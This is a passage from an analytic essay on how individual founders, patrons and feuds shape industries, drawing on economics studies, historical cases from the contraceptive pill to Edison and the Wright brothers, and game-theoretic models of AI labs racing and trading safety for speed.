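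By contrast, *Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) found that company policy changed no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the company's performance. Policy changed a lot when the departure was connected with the company's situation.

The disagreement starts with why managers change jobs. Those in Bertrand and Schoar's study moved because another company wanted them. Suppose a board decides that its company has too little debt and hires somebody known for borrowing. Debt rises, and the increase counts as the new manager's effect, even though the board would have hired a similar manager and debt would have risen anyway if he had turned the job down. When a chief executive leaves unexpectedly, the board has not just decided to change course, so it can look for a successor who will carry on as before.

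A second problem is the statistical test, usually an F-test of whether the managers' terms in the model explain more than chance would. A company's debt or research budget drifts slowly, so its values in neighboring years are similar. A term covering one manager's five years will therefore pick up something distinctive even if he did nothing, and the F-test can easily count this drift as style. Fee and colleagues judged the test unsuitable for this purpose. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial “style”*, repeated Bertrand and Schoar's analysis and found generally weaker effects. When they shuffled the managers' periods of employment at random, the results were generally as strong as with the real periods.

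The choice of manager still appears to matter. Fee and colleagues found that policy changed most after a planned departure when the company had many good candidates to choose from. This suggests that boards choose managers for the policies they expect them to pursue, and that the managers then pursue those policies. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, found that managers also affect how exposed a company is to swings in the whole market. But they too followed managers between jobs, which again raises the question of why those managers moved.

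### When a leading scientist dies

Individuals also influence a field through what other people decide not to attempt. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) identified 452 scientists, out of 12,935 eminent life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They used software that finds articles on similar subjects to define 3,076 narrow fields around these scientists' recent papers, and compared those fields with 31,142 fields around similar scientists who had not died.

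After star scientists died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the stars' fields than the comparison predicted, while other researchers published 8.6% more. Within five years the other researchers had made up the whole loss. Many of them came from outside the field and did not build on the dead scientist's work, and the number of their papers among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%. The deaths therefore barely changed how much research the fields produced, but they changed who did it and its direction.

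Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used their control over grants or journals to keep others out. But fewer outsiders came in when a star's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication.

They also warn against applying their results to "big science", where equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do all the work. Training frontier models is that kind of science. Much safety research outside the labs is closer to biology, with small groups working on separate problems, so the loss of a dominant researcher there might well let in new ideas. The loss of a dominant donor would be different, because AI safety has no public funder on the scale of the National Institutes of Health, whose grants to newcomers in biology rose by about 12% after a star scientist died.

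### Disagreement and spin-offs

A senior employee can influence an industry by leaving to start a spin-off, a new company in the same business. In many innovative industries, at least a fifth of new companies are spin-offs, and they usually do better than other newcomers. *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (Klepper and Thompson, 2009) brings together studies of industries including cars, tyres, computer chips, disk drives, lasers, biotechnology, law firms and wineries, and examines individual cases in cars, chips and lasers. In 1906, for example, the head of sales and the chief engineer of Olds Motor Works left after the owners withdrew support for a car the two had proposed. The laser company Spectra-Physics decided against making a smaller version of one of its lasers, so a manager who had worked on the idea left and co-founded Uniphase, which succeeded with it in hand-held scanners.

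Klepper and Thompson built a mathematical model of such disputes. In the model, a company's value depends on how close its strategy is to an ideal one that nobody knows. The managers start with the same opinion, receive new evidence every year and tell each other honestly what they think. Their opinions would normally converge, but one manager has better information than his colleagues, who do not realise it, so he gives his own evidence more weight than they do.

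The company adopts a compromise between all the managers' opinions. Suppose the better-informed manager thinks the best strategy is at 10 on some scale and the company settles on 7. The loss, as he sees it, is the square of the difference, or 9. He leaves as soon as the loss reaches the cost of starting his own company. If that cost is 6, he leaves, but he would have stayed if the company had settled on 8, because the loss would have been 4.

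The model also predicts when people will leave. At first nobody has any evidence, so nobody disagrees. After many years there is so much evidence that the managers agree again, however they weigh it. The typical size of the disagreement is proportional to

√t ÷ (s + u × t)

where t is the company's age, s is how noisy each year's evidence is and u is how uncertain the managers were at the start. (Both s and u are variances.) Disagreement is greatest when t equals s ÷ u, so a company that starts out very uncertain but learns quickly should split early. In cars, chips, lasers and law firms, spin-offs became more frequent until the parent was about 14 years old, and then less frequent. Disk drives and tyres did not show this pattern. Spin-offs were also more common at successful companies, and around the time of a takeover or the arrival of a new chief executive.

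OpenAI fits most of this pattern. It was five years old when Anthropic's founders left and eight when Sutskever left, and it was a leading lab both times. Anthropic's founders left less than two years after OpenAI created its for-profit company and began to depend on Microsoft, and Sutskever left about six months after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. But the test is loose, because almost any senior departure from a successful young company would pass it.

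The subject of the disagreement fits this pattern less well. Typically, a company rejects a technical idea, but OpenAI was already betting on larger and larger models, as Amodei wanted. Thompson and Chen's *Disagreements, Employee spinoffs and the Choice of Technology* describes a closer match, noting that many people start spin-offs to continue with old ideas that their employers are abandoning. Anthropic's founders describe their departure in roughly this way, with caution as the idea that OpenAI was abandoning.

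In Klepper and Thompson's model, companies split even though nobody lies, bears a grudge or wants credit, which supports the structural account. If successful young labs tend to produce rivals anyway, the quarrel between Altman and Amodei may have decided when OpenAI's first big rival appeared, and who ran it, more than whether there would be one. Patrons can also matter in the model, because they lower the cost of starting a company. With Tallinn ready to invest, a smaller disagreement was enough to make leaving worthwhile.

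### How much of this applies to AI labs

There are too few AI labs to repeat these studies on them, so we have to rely on analogy, which works better for some findings than for others.

The studies of founders apply mainly to a lab's first years. The median firm in Becker and Hvide's first paper had three employees in its first year, and frontier labs soon outgrow that. The studies' results are a reasonable guide to how badly DeepMind would have suffered if Hassabis had died in 2011, but a poor guide to what would happen if a trillion-dollar company lost its chief executive.

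Jones and Olken's finding about weak constraints is more relevant to large labs, because countries are large organisations too. It implies that Meta would change more if it lost Zuckerberg than Microsoft would if it lost its chief executive. We cannot infer from it whether Meta's AI would become safer or more dangerous, since economic growth rose after some autocrats died and fell after others. Founders also face pressures that many autocrats do not, because their staff can resign or protest, as OpenAI's did over Brockman's political donations, and their customers can go elsewhere.

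Rapid change probably makes individuals matter more, but the evidence is thin. Dessein and Santos argue in a theoretical paper, *Managerial Style and Attention*, that managers in complex environments concentrate their limited attention in ways that magnify small differences in expertise, so two similar companies can end up behaving very differently. Becker and Hvide found somewhat larger losses after a founder's death in industries that grew faster or spent more on research, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. Frontier AI is growing extremely fast and spends extremely heavily on research, so if the pattern is real, it should be strong there.

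Ewens and Marx's results suggest that investors can improve a company by replacing its founder, at least by commercial measures, which may not include safety. But the founder may be the reason they invested. Using confidential data from Brazil's central bank, Medeiros Junior found that start-ups' credit fell by 63% after they lost a founder, mainly when the founder was also a manager. Safe Superintelligence had no product when it raised its first $1 billion, and investors probably would not have paid that much for the same plan without Sutskever.

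## Patrons and feuds in the history of earlier technologies

Frontier AI is too young for anyone to know what happens once its patrons and feuds are gone. Older technologies are a better guide because their donors have died and their lawsuits have ended.

This section uses six cases, four of patrons and two of feuds. All ended long enough ago for us to know what came next, and all left letters, accounts or court papers. But people mostly remember such cases because something important came of them, which makes the individuals look more powerful than they were. Suppose 100 rich people each back an unlikely invention, and five of the inventions work. Biographers will write about those five patrons, and their readers will conclude that a determined patron usually succeeds, even though the other 95 may have been just as determined.

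The economic historian Zorina Khan similarly argues in *Now and Then* (2021) that enthusiasts for innovation prizes design grand schemes without representative data. She writes that when she raised cautionary examples at a workshop, the usual answer was that "this time is different".

Histories can also obscure the role of patrons. The Californian heiress Lillian Lincoln Howell gave at least $95,000 to research on in vitro fertilisation between 1969 and 1978, while Britain's Medical Research Council refused to support it. According to *IVF*, a history of the women who helped to develop the technique, an earlier account mentioned her without naming her. Howell still funded a famous success, however, and studying only successes would give a skewed picture of patronage. Two of the six cases partly correct for this, since one patron's prizewinning aircraft never went into production and another's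 money did great harm.

### Katharine McCormick and the contraceptive pill

Katharine McCormick earned a biology degree from MIT in 1904 and married an heir to the International Harvester farm machinery fortune. She had known Margaret Sanger, the leading American campaigner for birth control, since 1917, and in the 1920s she smuggled diaphragms into the country for Sanger's clinics. But her husband had schizophrenia, and while she fought his family over his money, she gave mainly to causes they approved of. His death in 1947 gave her control of $15 million, according to PBS's *Katharine Dexter McCormick (1875-1967)*.

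On 8 June 1953 Sanger took McCormick to meet Gregory Pincus, a biologist who had lost his post at Harvard and ran a small lab near Worcester, Massachusetts. McCormick wrote him a cheque that day for $40,000, or $20,000 according to HistoryNet. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Spawning Birth Control* puts her later gifts at $150,000 to $180,000 a year and the total at more than $2 million, about $20 million in today's money. At that rate, she would have spent a little over $1 million by 1960, when the United States approved the pill as a contraceptive. Sanger had suggested spreading the money across several universities, but McCormick refused because she wanted a product in her lifetime.

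McCormick paid to turn hormones into a contraceptive and test it on women, a step that nobody else would take. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association that promotes charitable giving, calls her the "sole and entire funder", which leaves out what others had already done. Pincus and his colleague Min Chueh Chang began testing the hormone progesterone on rabbits in 1951, according to Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *Gregory Goodwin Pincus (1903-1967)*, and Sanger's federation paid for a small project. By 1952, chemists at the drug companies Syntex and Searle had made versions of the hormone that women could swallow. Pincus's team screened nearly 200 compounds from drug companies, according to O&G Magazine's *Making headlines*.

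Legal risk and controversy, rather than cost, held the others back. Thirty American states still restricted the sale or use of contraceptives. Searle was so worried about liability that it sent Pincus its compound in unmarked containers, according to the ABA Journal's *May 9, 1960*. *Women's Trials* (Junod and Marks, 2002) describes how Britain's Medical Research Council declined even to monitor the new drug because the subject was too sensitive. The most likely alternative patron was the Population Council, which John D. Rockefeller III founded in 1952, but in the 1960s it put much of its effort into intrauterine devices, which a doctor has to fit. A different patron might therefore have produced a different contraceptive first.

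The pill would probably have arrived without McCormick. By 1958 doctors were prescribing Norlutin, a similar hormone sold by Parke Davis, for menstrual problems and infertility, and they were free to prescribe it for other purposes. Searle's pill, Enovid, went on sale in 1957 as a treatment for menstrual disorders. By the most commonly cited figure, more than 500,000 American women were taking it by 1959, which suggests that many of them wanted it as a contraceptive. Some company would eventually have noticed that market. By about 1960 the Ford Foundation and the National Institutes of Health were also paying for a training programme at Pincus's lab, according to *In memoriam*, an obituary of one of his colleagues. A reasonable guess is that McCormick brought the pill forward by about five years.

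Those five years mattered because the rules changed partway through them. In October 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and researchers to obtain consent from most trial subjects. Pincus had worked under the older rules, with a patron who constantly urged him to hurry. WGBH's *How the Pill Was Born in Massachusetts* (2016) reports that some doses were far too high, some side effects were severe, and some women did not know they were part of an experiment. The Food and Drug Administration could do little to compensate for this. In 1958 it had three full-time and four part-time physicians to review every new drug, and it gave the contraceptive application to a doctor who had not finished his residency. Without McCormick, women would have waited longer for the pill, but the women in the trials would probably have had more protection.

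McCormick's money created the pill, which could pay for itself once Searle was able to sell it openly, but research on better contraceptives still needed a patron. *The new contraceptive revolution* describes how the big drug companies later abandoned that research, although many women give up existing methods because of side effects.

### The Guggenheims and the safe aircraft

Daniel Guggenheim, the head of a copper-mining family, set up a fund for aeronautics in January 1926. He gave it more than $2.5 million, roughly $45 million today, and his son Harry ran it. Orville Wright and Charles Lindbergh were among the trustees.

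In May 1926, four months after the fund began, Congress passed the first law to license aircraft and pilots. By then a federal research committee had run its own aeronautical laboratory for several years. The fund contributed by asking for more safety than the law required and paying people to find out whether it was possible.

In April 1927 it announced a Safe Aircraft Competition, which mainly addressed the danger of stalling. When an aircraft flies too slowly, air stops flowing smoothly over the wing, the lift collapses, and the aircraft may drop into a spin. An aircraft that can fly very slowly without stalling is easier to land in a field after an engine failure, but a wing large enough for slow flight usually lowers the top speed. Entries therefore had to fly safely at 35 miles per hour and also reach at least 110, according to *Curtiss 54 Tanager* (2024). They also had to take off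 and climb to 35 feet within 500 feet of their starting point, and carry two people for three hours.

The arithmetic shows how hard this was. In level flight the lift must equal the weight, and the lift from a given wing grows with the square of the speed. Between the top speed and the lowest speed, the wing therefore has to become more effective by a factor of

(110 ÷ 35)² ≈ 9.9

An ordinary wing of the time could not manage a tenfold range. The two leading entries, from the American company Curtiss and the British company Handley Page, had automatic wing slots that opened at low speed and kept the air flowing smoothly. Frederick Handley Page held a patent on such slots, and Time reported that he was suing Curtiss for three times whatever prize it won.

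The contest drew 27 entrants. Curtiss won the $100,000 first prize with its Tanager in January 1930. The Handley Page aircraft failed to reach the required gliding speed of 38 miles per hour, according to a press agency report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Daniel and Harry Guggenheim* reports that it lost by a single point, which may be a garbled account of the same near miss.

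The Tanager never went into production. This was not a failure by the fund's standard, because the fund had said that it wanted to encourage designers and did not expect an aircraft ready for general use. But the slots were older than the contest, which mainly tested and publicized them. Private pilots still lose control at low speed, and loss of control is still the leading cause of fatal accidents in private flying. Buyers do not seem to have wanted this kind of safety enough to pay for it.

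The fund had much more effect elsewhere. It gave money to build or expand aeronautics schools at several universities, including Caltech, MIT, Stanford and Michigan. It also ran a laboratory to study flying in fog. In September 1929 an army pilot, James Doolittle, took off, flew a circuit and landed there with a hood over his cockpit, using instruments alone. Time wrote that year that the fund had helped American aviation more than any other private agency. That was probably true, though the fund had little private competition. The army and the National Bureau of Standards were also working on radio navigation, so instrument flight would have come within a few years without the Guggenheims.

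Harry Guggenheim closed the fund in 1930, as planned, and the projects that lasted were those that universities or airlines had their own reasons to continue. The universities kept their professors and wind tunnels. Caltech's laboratory attracted the Hungarian engineer Theodore von Kármán from Germany, and a group of his students who were interested in rockets started what became NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Airlines adopted instrument flying because they lost money every time fog grounded them. Neither universities nor airlines took up the contest, although a federal official, Eugene Vidal, held a competition for cheap, safe private aircraft a few years later.

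### Rockefeller money and molecular biology

From 1933 to 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation paid for research that applied the methods of physics and chemistry to living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Warren Weaver, the mathematician in charge, is widely credited with coining the term "molecular biology" for this work in 1938. Admirers give Weaver and the foundation much more credit. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly". *A Report on Scientific Branch Creation*, a forum post recommending an essay on the subject, says "one dude called Warren Weaver, basically created the field".

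Kohler's *The management of science* (1976) describes Weaver as a new kind of figure, a "manager of science", who set policy for a whole area of research without supervising the work in detail. In Kohler's account, Weaver steered research by choosing which kind of biology to fund. The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged the standard story in 1982. She accepted that the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods in biology, but argued that it did not directly help to establish molecular biology as a distinct discipline.

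The two historians disagree less than their dispute suggests. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* cites both for the view that Weaver was committed to research across disciplines and that philanthropy played a vital part in the early days. How much credit he deserves depends largely on how molecular biology is defined. If it was a set of techniques, such as using X-rays to work out the shape of proteins, Weaver's money did a great deal to spread it. If it was the study of how genes carry information, he paid for many of the tools before most biologists were asking that question. Abir-Am's objection applies mainly to the second definition, which is also the one people have in mind when they credit Weaver with the discovery of DNA's structure.

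In 1939 the foundation gave a grant that kept Max Perutz, an Austrian refugee in Cambridge, working on the structure of haemoglobin when he had few other ways to support himself. In 1947 the Medical Research Council took over the funding and set up a unit around him. James Watson and Francis Crick were working in that unit when they found the structure of DNA in 1953, two years after Weaver's programme ended. The foundation had changed who was working in the field, and by the time it left, governments had become willing to pay for the research. If it had left in 1938, Perutz might well have had to give up.

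### The Eugenics Record Office

Rockefeller money also went to eugenics, the project of improving the population by controlling who had children. The movement's American headquarters was the Eugenics Record Office on Long Island. In 1910 the biologist Charles Davenport persuaded Mary Harriman, a railway magnate's widow, to pay for it. Her first gift was $10,000, according to Eugenics Archive's *Eugenics Record Office (ERO)*. She later handed the office to the Carnegie Institution of Washington with an endowment of $500,000, a figure from the office's own records, reproduced in DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (2)*.

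The office collected family histories and used them to label people as hereditarily unfit. Its superintendent, Harry Laughlin, wrote a model sterilisation law and advised Congress on immigration. American states eventually sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws. The office's research also helped to keep refugees out of the country, according to a New York Times article summarised in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Dark history of eugenics spotlightlighted in New York University exhibit* (2014).

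The eugenics movement was already under way when Harriman began funding it. Indiana had passed a sterilisation law in 1907, and Carnegie had supported Davenport's other research since the early 1900s. Carnegie Science's *Statement on Eugenics Research* admits that the institution's researchers helped to lead the movement for more than 30 years, with the support of mainstream American scientists. But Harriman gave the movement a permanent staff and headquarters, and Carnegie's name gave it prestige. Without them, states would still have passed sterilisation laws, though perhaps fewer, and probably not in Laughlin's wording.

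In 1935 a panel convened by Carnegie concluded that the Eugenics Record Office's research had no scientific merit, but Carnegie didn't close the office until the end of 1939. It may have been slow to act partly because the office cost so little. The office spent just over $1 million in 29 years, and after subtracting the income from Harriman's endowment, the cost to Carnegie was "very small", according to DNA Learning Center's *Notes on the history of the Eugenics Record Office (6)*. The office kept those accounts itself and had a reason to make its costs look low. Still, an endowment protects an idea, whether good or bad, from a patron's change of mind.

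The office closed when Carnegie withdrew its funding, but the laws its research had helped to pass remained. States went on sterilising people into the 1970s, and the immigration quotas Laughlin had promoted lasted until 1965.

### Edison against Westinghouse

In 1882 Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York that supplied direct current, which flows in one direction, at 110 volts. He chose a low voltage partly for safety, but it was also a serious commercial weakness. Millard explains in *Thomas Edison, The Battle of the Systems* that sending such a current more than about a mile was uneconomic because the copper wires had to be so thick.

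The reason is simple physics. The power that a wire delivers is the voltage times the current, but the power it wastes as heat grows with the square of the current:

delivered = V × I  wasted = I² × R

Here V is the voltage, I is the current and R is the wire's resistance. If a company multiplies the voltage by ten, it can deliver the same power with a tenth of the current and waste only a hundredth as much power in the wire. Or it can waste the same amount and use a wire with a hundredth of the copper. Alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, made this practical because a transformer can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it again near the customer. George Westinghouse opened his first commercial alternating-current system in Buffalo in 1886.

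Edison argued that alternating current would kill people, and he had some justification. Edison Papers, a research project at Rutgers University, counts at least five deaths from high-voltage lines in New York in the last four months of 1889 alone. He also seems to have had motives other than beating Westinghouse. He chose low voltage four years before Westinghouse became a competitor, and *Harold P. Brown and the Executioner's Current* (Hughes, 1958) reports that he opposed using the rights to a European alternating-current system that his own company had acquired in 1886.

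The companies around him were more cynical. Harold Brown, an electrical engineer, killed dogs, calves and a horse with alternating current in public demonstrations and at Edison's laboratory, and lobbied to ban high-voltage alternating current. When New York decided to execute criminals by electricity, he arranged for the state to use Westinghouse generators, so that people would think of Westinghouse's alternating current as the "executioner's current". In August 1889 the New York *Sun* printed 45 letters, apparently from Brown's desk, that showed him working with the Edison company and with Thomson-Houston, another electrical firm. Thomson-Houston had been selling alternating-current equipment since 1887, so it can hardly have believed that the technology was too dangerous to sell.

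Brown's figures are no more reliable than his methods. He claimed that alternating current had killed 30 people by 1890, while Westinghouse's investigators found only one death it might have caused. Neither side was neutral, and the true number was probably somewhere in between. Edison's own role is also unclear. Scientific American's *The Westinghouse/Edison Rivalry* says that he secretly paid Brown. Edison Papers blames the Edison lighting companies, not Edison, for obtaining the generator used in the first execution by electric chair.

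Alternating current prevailed despite the campaign against it. Brown's attempts to ban high-voltage alternating current in New York failed, and so did a bill that Edison supported in Virginia. New power companies chose alternating-current systems because they were cheaper to build and run. The generators at Niagara Falls, which started in 1895, showed that alternating current could carry power from a remote waterfall to a city. By 1917 it made up more than 95% of the electricity generated in the United States.

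But Edison's system lasted longer than the popular story suggests. Millard found that direct current remained common until the First World War because trams and lifts needed motors that could start under a heavy load, which early alternating-current motors did badly. Companies generated alternating current in large stations and converted some of it to direct current for city centres. Strict safety rules also slowed the spread of alternating current in North America and stopped it for a time in Britain. Edison's campaign may have contributed to those rules, although local councils also wanted to protect the small power stations they owned. Engineers eventually made high voltage safer through insulation, transformers and better wiring.

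The quarrel ended in 1892, when Edison's company merged with Thomson-Houston to form General Electric and Edison left the business. The new company began making alternating-current equipment at once. It had the same customers and most of the same patents as before, which suggests that Edison's stubbornness had held the company back, but the merger also brought in Thomson-Houston's engineers, who already made such equipment. Edison's company probably lost several years because of him. The country lost much less, because Westinghouse was already selling alternating-current equipment. The technology did not depend on Westinghouse either. His system combined French, British, Hungarian and German ideas, and according to the Schenectady Digital History Archive, Nikola Tesla and the Italian physicist Galileo Ferraris invented the alternating-current motor independently at the same time.

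### The Wright brothers against Curtiss

In 1906, Orville and Wilbur Wright patented their method of keeping an aircraft level by twisting the wings and turning the rudder at the same time. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder who had turned to aircraft, used small hinged surfaces on the wings instead. The Wrights sued him in 1909, winning in federal court in 1913 and on appeal the next year. The feud became bitterly personal. Many writers have blamed it for the weakness of American aviation, and according to an article in Time, the industry "would suffer immeasurably as a result". After the United States entered the First World War in 1917, its combat pilots in France flew European designs.

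Katznelson and Howells (2015), in *The myth of the early aviation patent hold-up*, reject this story. They argue that government officials invented the patent crisis in 1917 to persuade Congress to let them take over aircraft patents cheaply. Their summary for Oxford University Press, *How the US government invented and exploited the "patent troll" hold-up myth* (2014), adds that the Wright side never stopped Curtiss from manufacturing, even after winning in court, and that he built the country's leading aircraft business. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, on a website about the Wright brothers, reports Katznelson and Howells's finding that production, patents and investment were all rising before 1917.

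Matt Levy, a lawyer for a computer industry trade group, found a gap in their case. Patent Progress's *Yes, The Aviation Industry Was Nearly Derailed by the Wright Brothers' Patent* (2015) cites a December 1916 newspaper story showing that Wright-Martin, which then owned the patent, did demand 5% of every manufacturer's revenue, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. The minimum would have hurt small firms. Any company with sales below $200,000 would have paid more than 5%, and one with sales of $50,000 would have paid 20%. Wright-Martin's president defended the minimum by saying, "If they cannot pay the $10,000, they cannot make good airplanes."

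Levy is right that officials did not invent the demand. But the demand came four months before America entered the war, too late to explain why the country was already behind. He also quotes a 1914 newspaper that called aviation "dormant" since the court's decision. That is better evidence, but it is one report against Katznelson and Howells's figures. Both sides have an interest in the answer. Levy's employer represented companies that often face patent claims, and Katznelson is an inventor who has campaigned for strong patents.

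Tom Crouch, a biographer of the Wrights, offers a simpler explanation in *Blaming Wilbur and Orville* (2015). A congressional study found that Germany spent $28 million on aviation between 1908 and 1913, about 64 times the $435,000 the United States spent. Conversable Economist's *After the Wright Brothers, Why Did US Mostly Lose the Airplane Market* (2015) quotes Crouch's observation that this put the United States thirteenth, behind Chile, Greece and Brazil. European governments bought aircraft because they expected a war, while American manufacturers would have had few customers even if they had not been feuding.

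The feud therefore seems to have affected who made money from American aircraft, and probably how well the Wright company's own designs kept up, more than what the country built. Wilbur died in 1912, and Orville sold the company in 1915. After winning in the appeals court, Orville sued Curtiss again but nobody else, according to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*. The hardest demand came from the investors who bought the patent after him, who had no part in the grudge but tried to charge the whole industry.

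In 1917 the government pushed aircraft manufacturers into a patent pool, an agreement to let one another use their patents for a small fee. The Wright royalty fell to 1%. Katznelson and Howells hypothesize that the pool discouraged innovation, citing a decline in patenting and a decade of slow growth in aircraft sales. An obvious alternative explanation is that the war had ended, the army had cancelled its orders, and cheap surplus aircraft had flooded the market.

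The two companies merged in 1929 to form Curtiss-Wright. A few months later Orville Wright chaired the judges who gave the Guggenheim prize to the Tanager, a Curtiss aircraft.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

McCormick's position in 1953 is closest to that of Thiel and Musk when they funded DeepMind. In both cases, the science had just become advanced enough to pursue, respectable institutions were avoiding the subject, and a small team needed a sum that one person could provide. Her gifts, in today's money, came to about half of what Musk gave OpenAI, but frontier labs have long needed far more than that. For safety research, which still depends on patrons, Weaver and the Guggenheims are better comparisons.

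Weaver's programme left a field that governments were ready to fund, and the Guggenheims left schools that universities wanted to keep. AI safety has not reached that point, because private donors still provide most of the money outside the labs. If its largest donor left now, the effect would be more like Rockefeller leaving molecular biology in 1938 than in 1951. The labs could take over some of the work, as Searle took over the pill. But companies choose research that suits their business, and they can later pull back, as drug companies did from contraception.

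Eugenics is a useful comparison for AI safety because of how it was funded. A few donors paid a small group of committed believers whose ideas influenced legislation, and years passed before any outsider with power over the budget examined the evidence. The comparison is limited, since AI safety researchers are not eugenicists and many of their results can be checked, such as whether a monitor catches a model that breaks its rules. But researchers who study catastrophes that have not happened get much less correction from events than aircraft designers, who learned of their errors from crashes, or electrical engineers, who learned of theirs from electrocutions. Regular reviews by outsiders who do not depend on the same donors would therefore be worth more to AI safety than they were to aeronautics.

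Edison's campaign resembles the arguments over AI regulation more closely. Critics accuse labs that warn about AI of trying to burden their competitors, and some labs may be doing so. But alternating current could kill people, whatever Thomson-Houston wanted, and we learn little about a hazard from the motives of those who warn about it. It is more useful to ask whether they held their view before it became profitable, as Edison did, and as Amodei and Musk did when they worried about AI before either had a lab of his own to promote. Even that only establishes sincerity, and Edison, who was sincere about the danger, was still wrong about the remedy.

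The Wright case is the poorest match, because patents have played almost no part in the rivalry between AI labs. Google holds a patent on the transformer and has not used it to stop competitors. The 1917 patent pool is more relevant. Labs now cite competition law as a reason they cannot agree to slow down, but in 1917 the US government got bitter rivals to share their most valuable patents within months, and the arrangement lasted until an antitrust case ended it in 1975. A government that wanted AI companies to cooperate could probably find a legal way to do it. But in 1917 the government wanted more aircraft quickly, and the manufacturers stood to gain from the orders. Persuading AI companies to sell less would be much harder.

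## Formal models of rivalry and safety

The feuds over electricity and aircraft mostly hurt the companies that fought them. Neither technology could cause a disaster that ruined every competitor at once, as many researchers fear advanced AI could. Few companies have raced under that kind of threat, so researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do. Some of their models include a number for how much each competitor minds losing to the others.

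### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

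A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e) × s. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

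(1 − e) × s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ ÷ e. The leader wants to be as safe as possible without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, or 1 if its lead is larger than e.

For example, when enmity is 0.5, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1. Winning would then be worth about 0.1 to it, the same as staying behind, which is worth half of 0.2. If enmity is only 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 50% although neither team's technology has changed.

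Leads vary, so Armstrong and colleagues averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have. The average gap between the best two of n teams is μ ÷ (n + 1), so when μ is no larger than e the average risk of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × (n + 1))

When μ is larger than e, some leads are big enough for complete safety, and the formula gains another term:

1 − μ ÷ (e × (n + 1)) + (μ − e)^(n + 1) ÷ (e × (n + 1) × μ^n)

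The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and an enmity (e) of 1, the risk is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 83%. If enmity falls to 0.25, the risk is 1 − 0.667 + 0.083, or about 42%. With enmity at 1, adding a third team raises the risk from about 83% to 87.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of μ.

| μ | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.25 | Three teams, e = 1 |
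|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96.7% | 86.7% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 83.3% | 41.7% | 87.5% |
| 2 | 41.7% | 12.0% | 53.1% |
| 10 | 9.7% | 2.5% | 14.0% |

These percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts, since nobody knows the value of μ or e for AI. Enmity makes the most difference in the middle rows. Even fairly friendly teams are reckless when winning depends almost entirely on cutting corners, and even bitter enemies can be careful without losing much of their chance when winning depends almost entirely on capability.

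The risk in this version of the model depends only on μ ÷ e, which is why 41.7% appears twice in the table. Cutting enmity to a quarter has the same effect as making capability four times as important. The harm a feud does therefore depends on how important capability is, which the founders can't control.

A quarrel that produces a spin-off can affect the risk in two ways, because it adds a team and may make the teams more hostile. With μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 0.25, adding a third team raises the risk from 42% to 53% if enmity stays the same, and to 88% if everyone's enmity rises to 1. Most of the increase to 88% in this example comes from the hostility. If enmity were already 1, a third team would add only about four points.

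More competitors can be dangerous even without hostility. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

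### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compared teams that know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or none. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, the risk is 42% when both know everyone's capabilities, 33% when each knows only its own and zero when they know none. A team that knows no capabilities can't tell whether a small cut in safety would change the result, but it would bear the extra risk whenever it won. Two teams that can see they are almost level know that a small cut could decide the race.

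This result can reverse when enmity is low. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the risk is 73% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows its rival's. Without that knowledge, a weak team can't tell whether its rival is stronger, so it cuts corners even when it is well ahead.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, made the model more realistic by adding luck. In their version the higher score only makes victory more likely:

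chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead))

Here the lead is the difference in scores, and m determines how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and an 88% chance when m is 20. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. They expect m to be low early in a field's development and to rise as researchers learn what works.

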